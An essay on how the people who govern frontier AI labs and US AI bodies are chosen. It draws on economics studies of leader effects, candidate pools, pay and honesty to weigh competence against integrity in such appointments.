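# Choosing Competent and Trustworthy People to Control Frontier AI: Elections, Appointments, Merit Selection and Boards

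## Who controls frontier AI today and who chose them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text, code and images and can then write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks in almost any field. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains such models. AI labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and several in China.

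A fairly small number of chief executives, founders, company directors, trustees and public officials decide what frontier AI labs build, when they release it and what precautions they take. Each of these people got their post through some procedure. Governments, courts, central banks and ordinary companies have long experience with such procedures, and some procedures bring in competent and honest people more reliably than others. The selector for a post is the person or body with the power to fill it, such as an electorate, a president, a board or a group of trustees. Founders have no selector, because they got their posts by starting the company.

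### The posts

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement at a company, in which the board of directors picks and supervises the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for neglecting their duties. Directors often have a main job elsewhere. For example, Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, runs the drug company Novartis.

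Boards usually hand detailed work to small committees, and some labs now have one for safety. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up Anthropic's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's stock market filing. OpenAI's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model.

A controlling shareholder has enough votes to settle shareholder decisions alone. With one vote per share, that takes about half the company. Supervoting shares carry more voting power than their economic stake, so their holders, usually founders, can control a company while owning much less of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes an extreme case in which Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company, hold a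 single share with 50.1% of the vote and no claim on profits.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. The law lets the directors decide how to balance the two, so it matters a good deal who they are. Each company also has a body above its board. Anthropic's is a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The main power of both bodies is to choose members of the board that runs the business.

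In government, a testing institute examines models and reports what it finds, while a regulator can set binding rules and punish companies that break them. The US road safety agency does both jobs for cars. Its staff crash them, publish the results and prescribe national standards, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). For frontier models, the Commerce Department has only a small testing centre, CAISSI, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

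The federal post closest to a chief AI regulator is the head of a task force that the president calls the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that the president chose Clayton for the job. The task force's announced work is to reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, rather than to issue licences or fines.

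### Who fills them

The table shows how people get and lose these posts at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in the US federal government. The Anthropic entries come mostly from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an advocacy group's reading of the company's filings.

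| Post | Who chooses | Who can remove | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, Anthropic | The board | The board | At the board's discretion |
| Chief executive, OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group, the business | The same board | At the board's discretion |
| Controlling founders, Anthropic | Themselves, by founding the company | No other shareholders, who have at most 49.9% of the vote | Until fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 days |
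| Director, Anthropic (majority of seats) | The trustees | The trustees | Three years, staggered, once the founders' share has lapsed |
| Director, Anthropic (other seats) | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes in the founders' hands | The same shareholders | As above |
| Director, OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation at any time; also two-thirds of shareholders, for at most a third of the board in twelve months | Until replaced |
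| Trustee, Anthropic | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company | No one named; a large shareholder majority can change the trust itself | One year |
| Director, OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation; OpenAI names no outside elector | No one named | None given |
| Safety committee member, Anthropic | The board, from its own members | The trustees, by removing the director from the board | While a director |
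| Safety committee member, OpenAI | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | None given |
| Head of CAISSI (testing institute) | The executive branch | The executive branch | Open-ended; an acting head at present |
| Head of the Super Intelligence Force (nearest post to a regulator) | The president | The president | At the president's discretion |

The table lists no controlling founder for OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. On those figures, holders of about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation would have to vote together to remove a director against its wishes.

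At Anthropic, a buyer of ordinary shares has almost no say. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering on November 18 at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion. The trustees choose four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The founders' share decides the election of the other three. The company itself warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted by Lichtenberg). The founders' economic stake is far smaller than their voting power. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million ordinary shares each, which is very roughly a tenth of the company for the seven together.

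Nobody in the table won their post in a public election. The president's appointees have only a weak connection to voters, through the president's own election. The Senate held Jay Clayton's confirmation hearing for intelligence chief in July 2026, nearly three months before the president added the AI task force to Clayton's duties, so senators were not considering Clayton for the AI role.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are directly elected, have leverage over OpenAI because they oversee the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity. They obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count, before agreeing not to oppose the 2025 reorganisation, and they could in principle step in if the Foundation's directors appointed people who undermined its mission. But voters choose an attorney general for many reasons, and supervising an AI company is probably not near the top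 of the list for most of them.

Unlike a chief executive hired by a board, Anthropic's co-founders have passed outside judgment only informally, by attracting investors and employees. KSL reports that the company defends their control in the filing by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true, since they know the technology and have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But the claim comes from the founders' own company, and no other shareholder can act on a different view.

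### Overseers and the people they oversee

The chain of appointments is circular at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees choose most of the board, and the board chooses the chief executive. The trustees also choose new trustees, but Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviewing. At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors appoint the directors of the business, who hire the chief executive. The current chief executive, Sam Altman, is also a director of the Foundation.

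Anthropic's board could hardly have avoided choosing the first trustees, since the trust did not exist until the company created it, and that choice has less influence as those trustees leave. In October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving from the original five. One seat was empty, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All three joined under the later rule that the sitting trustees select new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic restated when Bernanke joined.

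Outsiders cannot easily tell whether consultation is a courtesy or something close to a veto. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted in early October that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might bind the trustees in their choice of directors. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trustees.

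Management also has a part in choosing directors. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. A selector can also weaken its own position by leaving a seat empty. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trustees' four board seats in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive normally entitled to break a tie.

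The bigger issue at OpenAI is the overlap between the two boards. Every Foundation director listed in *Our structure* also sits on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY joined both boards in July 2026, and that Bret Taylor chairs both. Foundation directors who judge the company's board are therefore mostly judging colleagues, and usually themselves as well. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means almost nothing. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and this has some merit, since directors who attend only the Foundation's meetings would know less about the company. But the overlap makes the Foundation a weak check on the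 company's board unless directors can keep their two roles separate.

In the most recent appointment, announced in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee, with only a non-voting observer's seat at the business. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the government's testing centre and had earlier been one of Anthropic's first trustees. Two rival labs and a government agency have therefore all selected him, probably partly because he is very good and partly because they had few candidates to choose from.

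CAISSI's case is different because the companies whose models it tests do not choose its head, so the worry is about whoever does. The centre has had no permanent director for months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. In either case, an acting head with another full-time job seems badly placed to resist pressure.

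### Choosing good people and giving people good incentives

An institution can get better decisions from a post by choosing a better person for it or by changing the incentives of whoever holds it, such as pay, praise and the risk of dismissal or a lawsuit. The selection effect is the part of the institution's performance that comes from who holds the post, and the rest of the difference that people make comes from incentives.

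Anthropic used both selection and incentives when it set up its trust. It looked for trustees with "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI. It also arranged that trustees own no shares and are paid only for their time, so that even a greedy trustee would gain nothing from a higher share price. The company's case for letting trustees elect directors rests largely on incentives, because directors who answer to the trust as well as to shareholders have a reason to give weight to the public benefit.

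An institution can also have a bad incentive regardless of who runs it. The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant, a right to extra shares, that pays out if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation would keep the warrant even if all its directors were replaced. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution would serve the public better.

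A toy calculation shows how the two approaches interact. Suppose a lab is about to release a dangerous model, and one person can stop it. Let *q* be the chance that the selector has picked somebody who would stop it whatever the personal cost, and let *d* be the chance that rewards and penalties would lead anybody else to stop it. Then

P(stop) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

An increase in *q* raises the chance of a stop by (1 − *d*) times the size of the increase. If incentives are strong, with *d* = 0.8, raising *q* by ten percentage points makes a stop only two points more likely. With *d* = 0.1, the same improvement in selection adds nine points. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a good deal. For example, incentives affect who wants the job, so *q* and *d* are not independent. Still, it seems right that choosing well matters more when rewards and penalties have less effect.

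Several of the posts in the table look like that. Outsiders may learn of a bad safety decision only long after it was made, if at all, and by then the person who made it may have left. Shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's founders while the founders' share lasts. Ordinary commercial decisions are easier to police because a board can act on quarterly revenue figures.

Many rules affect both who holds power and how they behave, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. The Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors at any time, so it can remove a bad one, and the threat of removal may also make the others behave. If officials who face re-election perform better than those who don't, the reason could be that voters picked better people or that the officials feared losing. One way to separate these explanations is to compare officials in their last permitted term, when they can't seek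 re-election, with the same officials in earlier terms.

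## What to select for, and how much selection can achieve

### Does the person in charge matter?

Careful selection is worth the trouble only if different people in the same post would get different results. We can't tell whether they would just by comparing leaders' records, because results also affect who holds the post. Voters tend to re-elect presidents in good times, and coups are rarer when growth is high, so a leader who had a long and prosperous time in office may have been lucky. Economists have therefore looked for leaders who left, or were absent, for reasons unrelated to how things were going.

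Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used leaders' deaths in office to test whether leaders affect economic growth. Their data covered the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and they studied the 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents and whose countries had usable growth figures. They left out assassinations because the troubles that lead to a killing may also hurt the economy. For each death, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before and the five years after. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth should vary no more than changes at other times in the same countries. Their variance was 31% higher around the deaths.

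That excess gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. Let σ be the standard deviation of annual growth, a measure of how widely it varies, and let *T* be the number of years on each side of the death. Let θ be the extra growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, chance contributes 2σ²/*T* to the variance of the change in growth, and the difference between the two leaders contributes 2θ². When the total is *J* times what chance alone would produce,

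θ² = (*J* − 1) × σ² / *T*

With *J* = 1.312, σ = 6 percentage points and *T* = 5, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This is a very large effect, since a country growing at 2% a year doubles its income in 35 years, while one growing at 3.5% takes 20. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true figure is higher.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, one of the two statistical tests would give a result this strong about 6% of the time, and the other about 2%. Growth changed sharply in some cases and barely changed in many others. In Mozambique, for example, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) reached nearly the same estimate with a different method. Berry and Fowler shuffled the order in which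 each country's leaders had served, and the shuffled order fitted the growth record better than the real one in only 3 of 1,000 shuffles.

Leaders seem to matter most when there are few constraints on their power. In autocracies, where Jones and Olken had 29 deaths to study, the estimate rises to 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. They found no detectable effect in democracies, though with only 22 deaths they could have missed a modest one. Among the autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties and undetectable in those with them. Ottinger and Voigtländer, in *History's Masters*, found a similar pattern among European monarchs, who inherited their thrones regardless of ability. Centuries of marriage between relatives made some monarchs much less able than others, more or less by chance. A monarch's ability had a sizeable effect on how well the state did, except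 where a parliament checked the monarch's power.

The evidence on companies is more mixed. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive cut operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. The result held for illnesses that stress doesn't cause, so failing firms were probably not making their bosses ill. Stays by other senior managers had about half the effect. The chief executive's absence did more damage in family firms and in firms with no board, where one person or family holds most of the power.

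A hospital stay shows what a firm loses when its chief executive is away, not what it would gain from a better one. A firm might suffer badly without a boss and yet do equally well under any of several people. This may partly explain why Berry and Fowler found almost nothing when they compared successive chief executives at nearly 600 large American companies. Of nine financial outcomes, only cash holdings clearly varied with the chief executive by more than chance would explain. They point out that the differences may be small because large companies are good at hiring and motivating chief executives, so that most perform about equally. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, disagree that the differences are small. They studied how share prices moved when chief executives died and concluded that many chief executives reduce shareholder value. The price movements also predicted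 later operating performance, so investors' judgments seem to have had some basis.

How much of this carries over to an AI lab depends mostly on what constrains its leaders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concluded in April that no institution could compel a frontier lab to change, delay or withdraw a deployment. That is too strong if it covers bodies inside the labs, since OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model. But outside institutions certainly had little power to compel the labs, and Anthropic's founders can outvote all its other shareholders. Chief executives also mattered more in Danish firms that, like the labs, grew quickly and employed highly educated people, although INSEAD (2020) describes those firms as small and medium-sized. Competition does constrain a lab's leaders, because a lab that waits too long may lose customers and staff to its rivals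 whoever runs it. On balance, the person in charge probably matters more at a frontier lab than at a typical large company. This is partly a guess, because the studies measured outcomes like growth, profits and share prices, not decisions about whether an AI model was safe to release.

### Competence and integrity in an AI post

Competence means the ability to reach good decisions in a given post, including judging evidence and running an organisation. People with integrity are honest, keep commitments even when breaking them would benefit them, and accept limits on their own power. Selectors can't observe either quality directly, so they have to look for signs of it that suit the post.

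For most posts in frontier AI, a large part of competence is technical judgement. A director on a safety committee needs to be able to tell whether a set of tests gives good reason to think a model is safe, but needn't know how to train one. A selector could test this by giving candidates the evidence from an old release decision and asking what they would have done and what else they would have wanted to know. Candidates also need to be willing to change their minds, because someone who understood AI well two years ago can be badly wrong now. To judge this, it helps to look at a candidate's dated predictions, and especially at what the candidate said and did after the ones that failed.

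Past results are often a worse guide, though a more tempting one. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the growth contributions of 650 national leaders who had served at least three years, and could distinguish only about 45 of them from zero. Luck and long-standing features of the country obscured the rest. They had to shrink a leader's raw growth record about sixfold towards that of a typical leader to get a sensible estimate of the leader's contribution. Much the same caution applies to an executive whose company grew quickly while the whole AI industry was booming.

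Personal characteristics are of some help in choosing leaders. Besley and colleagues, as summarised by Berry and Fowler, found that economic growth rose when a more educated leader replaced a less educated one and fell in the opposite case. Age is a less reliable guide. Jenter and colleagues found that the deaths of old chief executives tended to raise share prices, but Jones and Olken found that a national leader's age did not predict how growth changed after the leader died.

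Integrity includes candour with overseers, which means telling them what they need to know, particularly bad news they would not have found on their own. Published statements are weak evidence of candour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for "tone from the top", quoting a statement that the company was committed to developing AI "responsibly and transparently". The assessors wanted more evidence of day-to-day leadership, which seems fair, since any company could publish that sentence. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that lab leaders answer questions about control of their companies in public and in their own words, which each could do without waiting for a rival. How fully they answered would be slightly better evidence. A former board chair or regulator could provide better evidence still by saying whether the candidate ever let them find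 out something important late or from somebody else.

Keeping a promise is evidence of trustworthiness only when it requires a sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This requires little sacrifice while no dangerous model exists, but a great deal when a competitor is about to release one. So the selector should look for occasions when a candidate stood to gain by breaking a promise, and find out whether they kept it.

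Whether someone will accept removal is harder to observe, since most people face dismissal once or never. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who fought the decision and was chief executive again within days. *Alignment conflict powerseeking*, a blog post prompted by the episode, treats his willingness to fight as strong evidence that he saw a real conflict between his goals and the board's. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a chief executive might share a board's aims and think it had got the facts wrong. The difference may not matter much to overseers, because they have lost most of their control if they can remove only a chief executive who agrees with their reasons.

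Overseers also need the courage to use their powers. A trustee who never wants to overrule anybody will probably accept removal gracefully but be no use when a lab is about to make a serious mistake.

### Stated values or willingness to take risks for power

People who follow the labs disagree about what to look for in lab leaders. Some give most weight to what leaders say they ultimately want, such as safe AI or widely shared benefits. Others care more about how much risk a leader will take to gain or keep power, including risk to other people's safety.

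The argument for looking at risk-taking is that, at almost every stage of a race between labs, a leader can gain power by giving up some safety. Power is useful for nearly any goal, so having good goals does little to remove the temptation. A leader's plans for the distant future matter mainly if that leader wins, while these trade-offs come up well before then. Much responsible-looking behaviour is also poor evidence of how a leader would handle them. Funding safety research barely weakens a lab's position, whereas holding back a strong model, or supporting a law that would slow the lab down, might weaken it considerably.

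*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay about researchers who entered AI because they feared it, makes a historical version of the argument. Many of these researchers went on to make AI more capable, arguing that stronger models would allow better safety research, or that faster progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. For example, a senior researcher at OpenAI described WebGPT, a system that could look things up online, as safety work because searching might make a model more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The essay concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power.

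The essay's author is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and other companies might soon have released something like ChatGPT anyway. But the history suggests that sincere people can find a safety reason for almost any step that also brings them influence.

One reason to select leaders for their values is that these posts may become very powerful. If one lab got far ahead of the rest, what its leaders wanted would matter enormously, and it might be too late to replace them. Refusing every risk could also be self-defeating, because a leader who gave up each advantage might lose the race to someone who cared only about winning. Similarly, a selector who insisted on unambitious people could end up with trustworthy leaders whose labs had lost their influence. Some risks may be worth taking, for instance if staying at the frontier gives a lab more say over the rules, but to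 judge whether they are, a selector has to know what the leader wants the power for.

Both sides have a point, but decisions about power are easier to check than statements about wanting safety, which anyone can make. Those decisions are also some of the best available evidence about values, because a person who gives up power for the sake of safety sacrifices something valuable for it. It therefore seems sensible to begin with conduct and to give values more weight where nobody can remove the person later. On this view, the intentions of Anthropic's founders matter more than those of a trustee whose term lasts a year. The worry about losing the race applies mainly to people who run labs. A regulator has no rival to beat, so there is less reason to accept one who takes risks for power.

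### How much a good choice gains

Suppose ten people want a post and the selector scores each for competence. The correlation between scores and true competence measures the quality of the assessment, from 0 for worthless to 1 for perfect. This example uses 0.4, though real assessments vary a good deal. For comparison, the growth records of national leaders must be shrunk sixfold to estimate the leaders' true quality. If a record is simply true quality plus unrelated luck, that implies a correlation of about 0.4 between the record and true quality (the square root of one-sixth).

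Measure scores and true competence in standard deviations from the average of the pool. If both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 above the mean. Only a fraction of that lead, equal to the correlation, reflects real competence. The expected gain over picking a candidate at random is therefore

0.4 × 1.54 = 0.62 standard deviations

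Someone 0.62 standard deviations above the average is better than about 73% of candidates, while a score 1.54 standard deviations above it would suggest someone better than about 94%. The selector should therefore expect some disappointment, even after a fair and well-run search. About one time in four, the top scorer would be less competent than the average candidate.

A gain of 0.62 is still worth having. If it applied to national leaders, and their effect on growth was as large as Jones and Olken estimated, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to growth each year. This is only an illustration, since their estimate describes people who took office, and shortlisted candidates may differ from one another more or less than those leaders did. Doubling the pool to twenty candidates would raise the gain to 0.75. Keeping the pool at ten but improving the assessment to a correlation of 0.5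 would raise it to 0.77.

Now suppose that competence and integrity have a correlation of −0.3 in the pool, so that abler candidates tend to be a little less trustworthy. The number is invented, but a shortlist could easily have a negative correlation even if the wider population doesn't. If people get onto it by being either very able or very trustworthy, and those who are neither never appear, then strength in one will tend to go with weakness in the other. A selector who looks only at competence then changes expected integrity by

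−0.3 × 0.62 = −0.19 standard deviations

Let the selector also score integrity, again with a correlation of 0.4, and choose the person with the highest sum of the two scores. The correlation between this sum and true competence is

0.4 × (1 − 0.3) / √(2 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4²)) = 0.20

and its correlation with true integrity is the same. The expected gain is now about 0.31 on each quality. Compared with choosing on competence alone, the selector has given up 0.31 standard deviations of competence for 0.50 of integrity. The table repeats the calculation for pools in which the two qualities are unrelated or go together.

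| Correlation of competence and integrity in the pool | Choosing on competence alone | Choosing on the sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Competence +0.62, integrity −0.19 | +0.31 on each |
| 0 | Competence +0.62, integrity 0 | +0.44 on each |
| +0.3 | Competence +0.62, integrity +0.19 | +0.55 on each |

Scoring candidates on both competence and integrity reduces the gain in competence in every row, but the loss is smallest when the two qualities go together. The gains also depend heavily on how well the selector can assess integrity. If the correlation between assessed and actual integrity is only 0.2, the gains for the pool in the first row are about 0.37 for competence and 0.09 for integrity.

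Many institutions treat integrity as a hurdle instead. If the selector drops the five candidates with the lowest integrity scores and then picks whoever looks most competent among the rest, with both assessments back at 0.4, the gains are roughly 0.37 and 0.17, a lower total than from adding the scores. A hurdle can still be better where one very dishonest appointee could do lasting harm, because the averages give no special weight to the worst cases.

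All of these figures assume normal distributions, independent candidates and scoring errors unrelated to anything else about the candidate. Each assumption could easily fail for AI posts. If most of the shortlist trained at the same two or three labs, the candidates will resemble one another and choosing among them will achieve less. If a few candidates are much worse than a normal distribution predicts, the averages understate the danger. And dishonest candidates may be better than honest ones at seeming competent in an interview, in which case selecting on competence alone would lower integrity by more than 0.19.

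## Who becomes a candidate

In the last example, choosing the top scorer out of ten gained 0.62 standard deviations of competence over the average candidate, so the quality of the appointment also depends on how good the average candidate was. The candidate pool consists of the people who are willing to take a post, eligible for it and known to the selector, and even a perfect assessment could only find the best of them. If something keeps more competent people away and lowers the pool's average by 0.62 standard deviations, choosing the top scorer out of ten from the weaker pool does no better, on average, than picking at random from the stronger one.

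### Why good people stay out

Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, set out a simple theory of how voters who all want able politicians can end up with poor ones. Able people usually earn more in private life, so they give up more by entering politics. Let *k* be an able person's private income, and let a less able person's be 1. Let π be the total value of holding office, including salary, status and better-paid work afterwards, let φ be the cost of campaigning, and let *P* be the chance of winning. An able person runs only if

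*P* × (π − *k*) ≥ φ

Some less able people campaign well enough to pass for able ones, so they have the same chance of winning, but their *k* is 1. Suppose, for illustration, that π = 2.5, φ = 0.2 and *k* = 2 for able people. Running is then worthwhile for an able person with at least a 40% chance of winning, and for a less able one with at least 13%. If π falls to 2.1, the less able person needs an 18% chance of winning, and no able person runs.

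Dishonest people have a similar advantage, because they can steal and so get more out of office. Voters may see all this and still have only poor candidates to choose from. When good candidates are scarce, the rewards of office don't rise to attract more of them, as prices would in an ordinary market. Bad politicians may even keep the rewards low to discourage better rivals.

Good candidates also tend to be more willing to join a body whose members are already good, because bad politicians lower the standing of the whole profession and make it harder for good ones to get anything done. Two institutions with the same rules and pay could therefore settle at very different levels of quality.

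Caselli and Morelli add that people who are both competent and honest need the strongest incentives to serve. If rewards are low enough, none of them run, and voters must choose between honest but incompetent candidates and competent but dishonest ones. Low rewards can therefore also produce a shortlist in which competence and integrity are negatively correlated, which makes selection harder.

### Sweden's able politicians

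The theory predicts mediocre politicians wherever office pays badly, but Sweden doesn't fit this prediction well. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked records of over 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010 to tax data and military enlistment tests. Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took these tests at 18 or 19. The tests included a written test of reasoning and, for those who did reasonably well on it, an interview with a psychologist about leadership.

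Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on reasoning, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. Mayors' scores on both tests matched those of chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, who earned substantially more. Family privilege explains little of this, because councillors also outscored their own siblings, and that gap was at least 70% as large as their lead over the general population.

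Municipal councils pay most members only for time spent in meetings. Yet even parties with almost no chance of filling a full-time post attracted people who were smarter than the average local citizen, so interest in the work must be part of the reward. Pay also seems to matter. The most able leading politicians were in municipalities that paid their mayors more relative to local earnings, although this is only a correlation.

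The parties also did much of the selecting. On a measure of earning power that adjusts for age, education and type of work, unsuccessful candidates scored 0.19 standard deviations above the population average, elected councillors 0.58 and mayors 1. So a large pool of only moderately able candidates can produce able leaders if someone selects well from it.

Caselli and Morelli could reply that they count status and satisfaction as rewards, and that Sweden is one of the places where good colleagues attract more good colleagues. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The Swedish tests also measured only the politicians' ability, not their honesty.

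### Changing the offer

Experiments give better evidence on what happens when an employer changes the rewards. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government drive to recruit 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. The programme advertised 5,000 pesos a month at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. It drew 2,254 applicants, who all sat a three-hour exam.

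J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers, summarizes the results in *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Applicants at the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. The higher wage raised the share of job offers accepted from about 43% to 58%, and it helped most where people least wanted to work. The researchers didn't measure how well the recruits did the job.

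*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) measured the performance of health workers in Zambia, where the government was hiring two for each of 167 rural communities. In half of 48 districts, chosen at random, the recruitment posters stressed the chance to rise to nurse or clinical officer, while in the rest they stressed service to family and neighbours. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned of the same career prospects, so they had the same incentives on the job. Any later difference between the two groups should therefore come from who was recruited.

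Workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, about 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. These workers also did not quickly leave for better jobs. By 2019, only five of the 307 workers from both groups had applied for higher professional training.

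The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results who seemed, on average, slightly less committed to the community, though the difference in commitment could easily be due to chance. Among the applicants with the best results, there was no sign of a difference in commitment. Ashraf and colleagues explain that very able people have other options, so those who apply for a modest job in a village must care about it. The hiring panels gave most weight to exam results, so they hired people who were both able and committed. A panel that picked at random might have hired more able but less committed people.

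### When dishonest people want the job

Honesty is harder to study because people rarely admit to being dishonest. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want government jobs. According to their 2014 draft, they asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report each result, and paid more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about a third of them reported totals that fewer than one honest student in a hundred would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to prefer government work.

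The task seems to predict dishonesty at work. Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had checked at random over two years in an earlier experiment. Nurses who reported above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Cheating predicted job preferences equally well among more and less able students, so an exam that picked the ablest applicants would not have screened out the dishonest ones.

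In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science to guess the result of a die roll, watch the roll on a screen and then report what they had guessed. Each student did this 40 times and earned money for correct guesses. If a student claims *Y* correct guesses, the estimated share of rounds in which they were prepared to cheat is

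(6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

An honest student would average about 6.7 correct guesses, which gives an estimated cheating rate of zero, while a student who claims 20 gets an estimate of 40%. Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

Corruption itself could explain the contrast, because dishonest people have more reason to apply for government jobs where officials can take bribes. Relative pay could also explain it. Danish graduates start on about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month more in the private sector, whereas governments in many poorer, more corrupt countries pay better than private employers. People who care a lot about money would then choose business in Denmark and government in those countries, and such people cheated more in the Danish experiment.

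Barfort and colleagues could not test the first explanation, but they tested the second by asking students which sector they would choose at different wages. Students who preferred the public sector even if private jobs paid 20,000 kroner a month more cheated 12 percentage points less than the rest. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once public jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner more. The title of the American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) slightly overstates this finding, since the students were answering hypothetical questions. Barfort and colleagues warn corrupt countries against simply cutting officials' pay, because that pay may give officials a reason not to risk dismissal.

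The Danish and Mexican results concern different qualities, so they need not conflict. Mexican applicants answered questions about their public spirit as part of an exam for a job they wanted. Hanna and Wang found that answers to direct questions about bribery and getting ahead did not predict who cheated at dice or was absent from work. The Mexican experiment is therefore good evidence that higher pay attracts more able applicants, but much weaker evidence that it does not attract less honest ones.

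### The pool for AI posts

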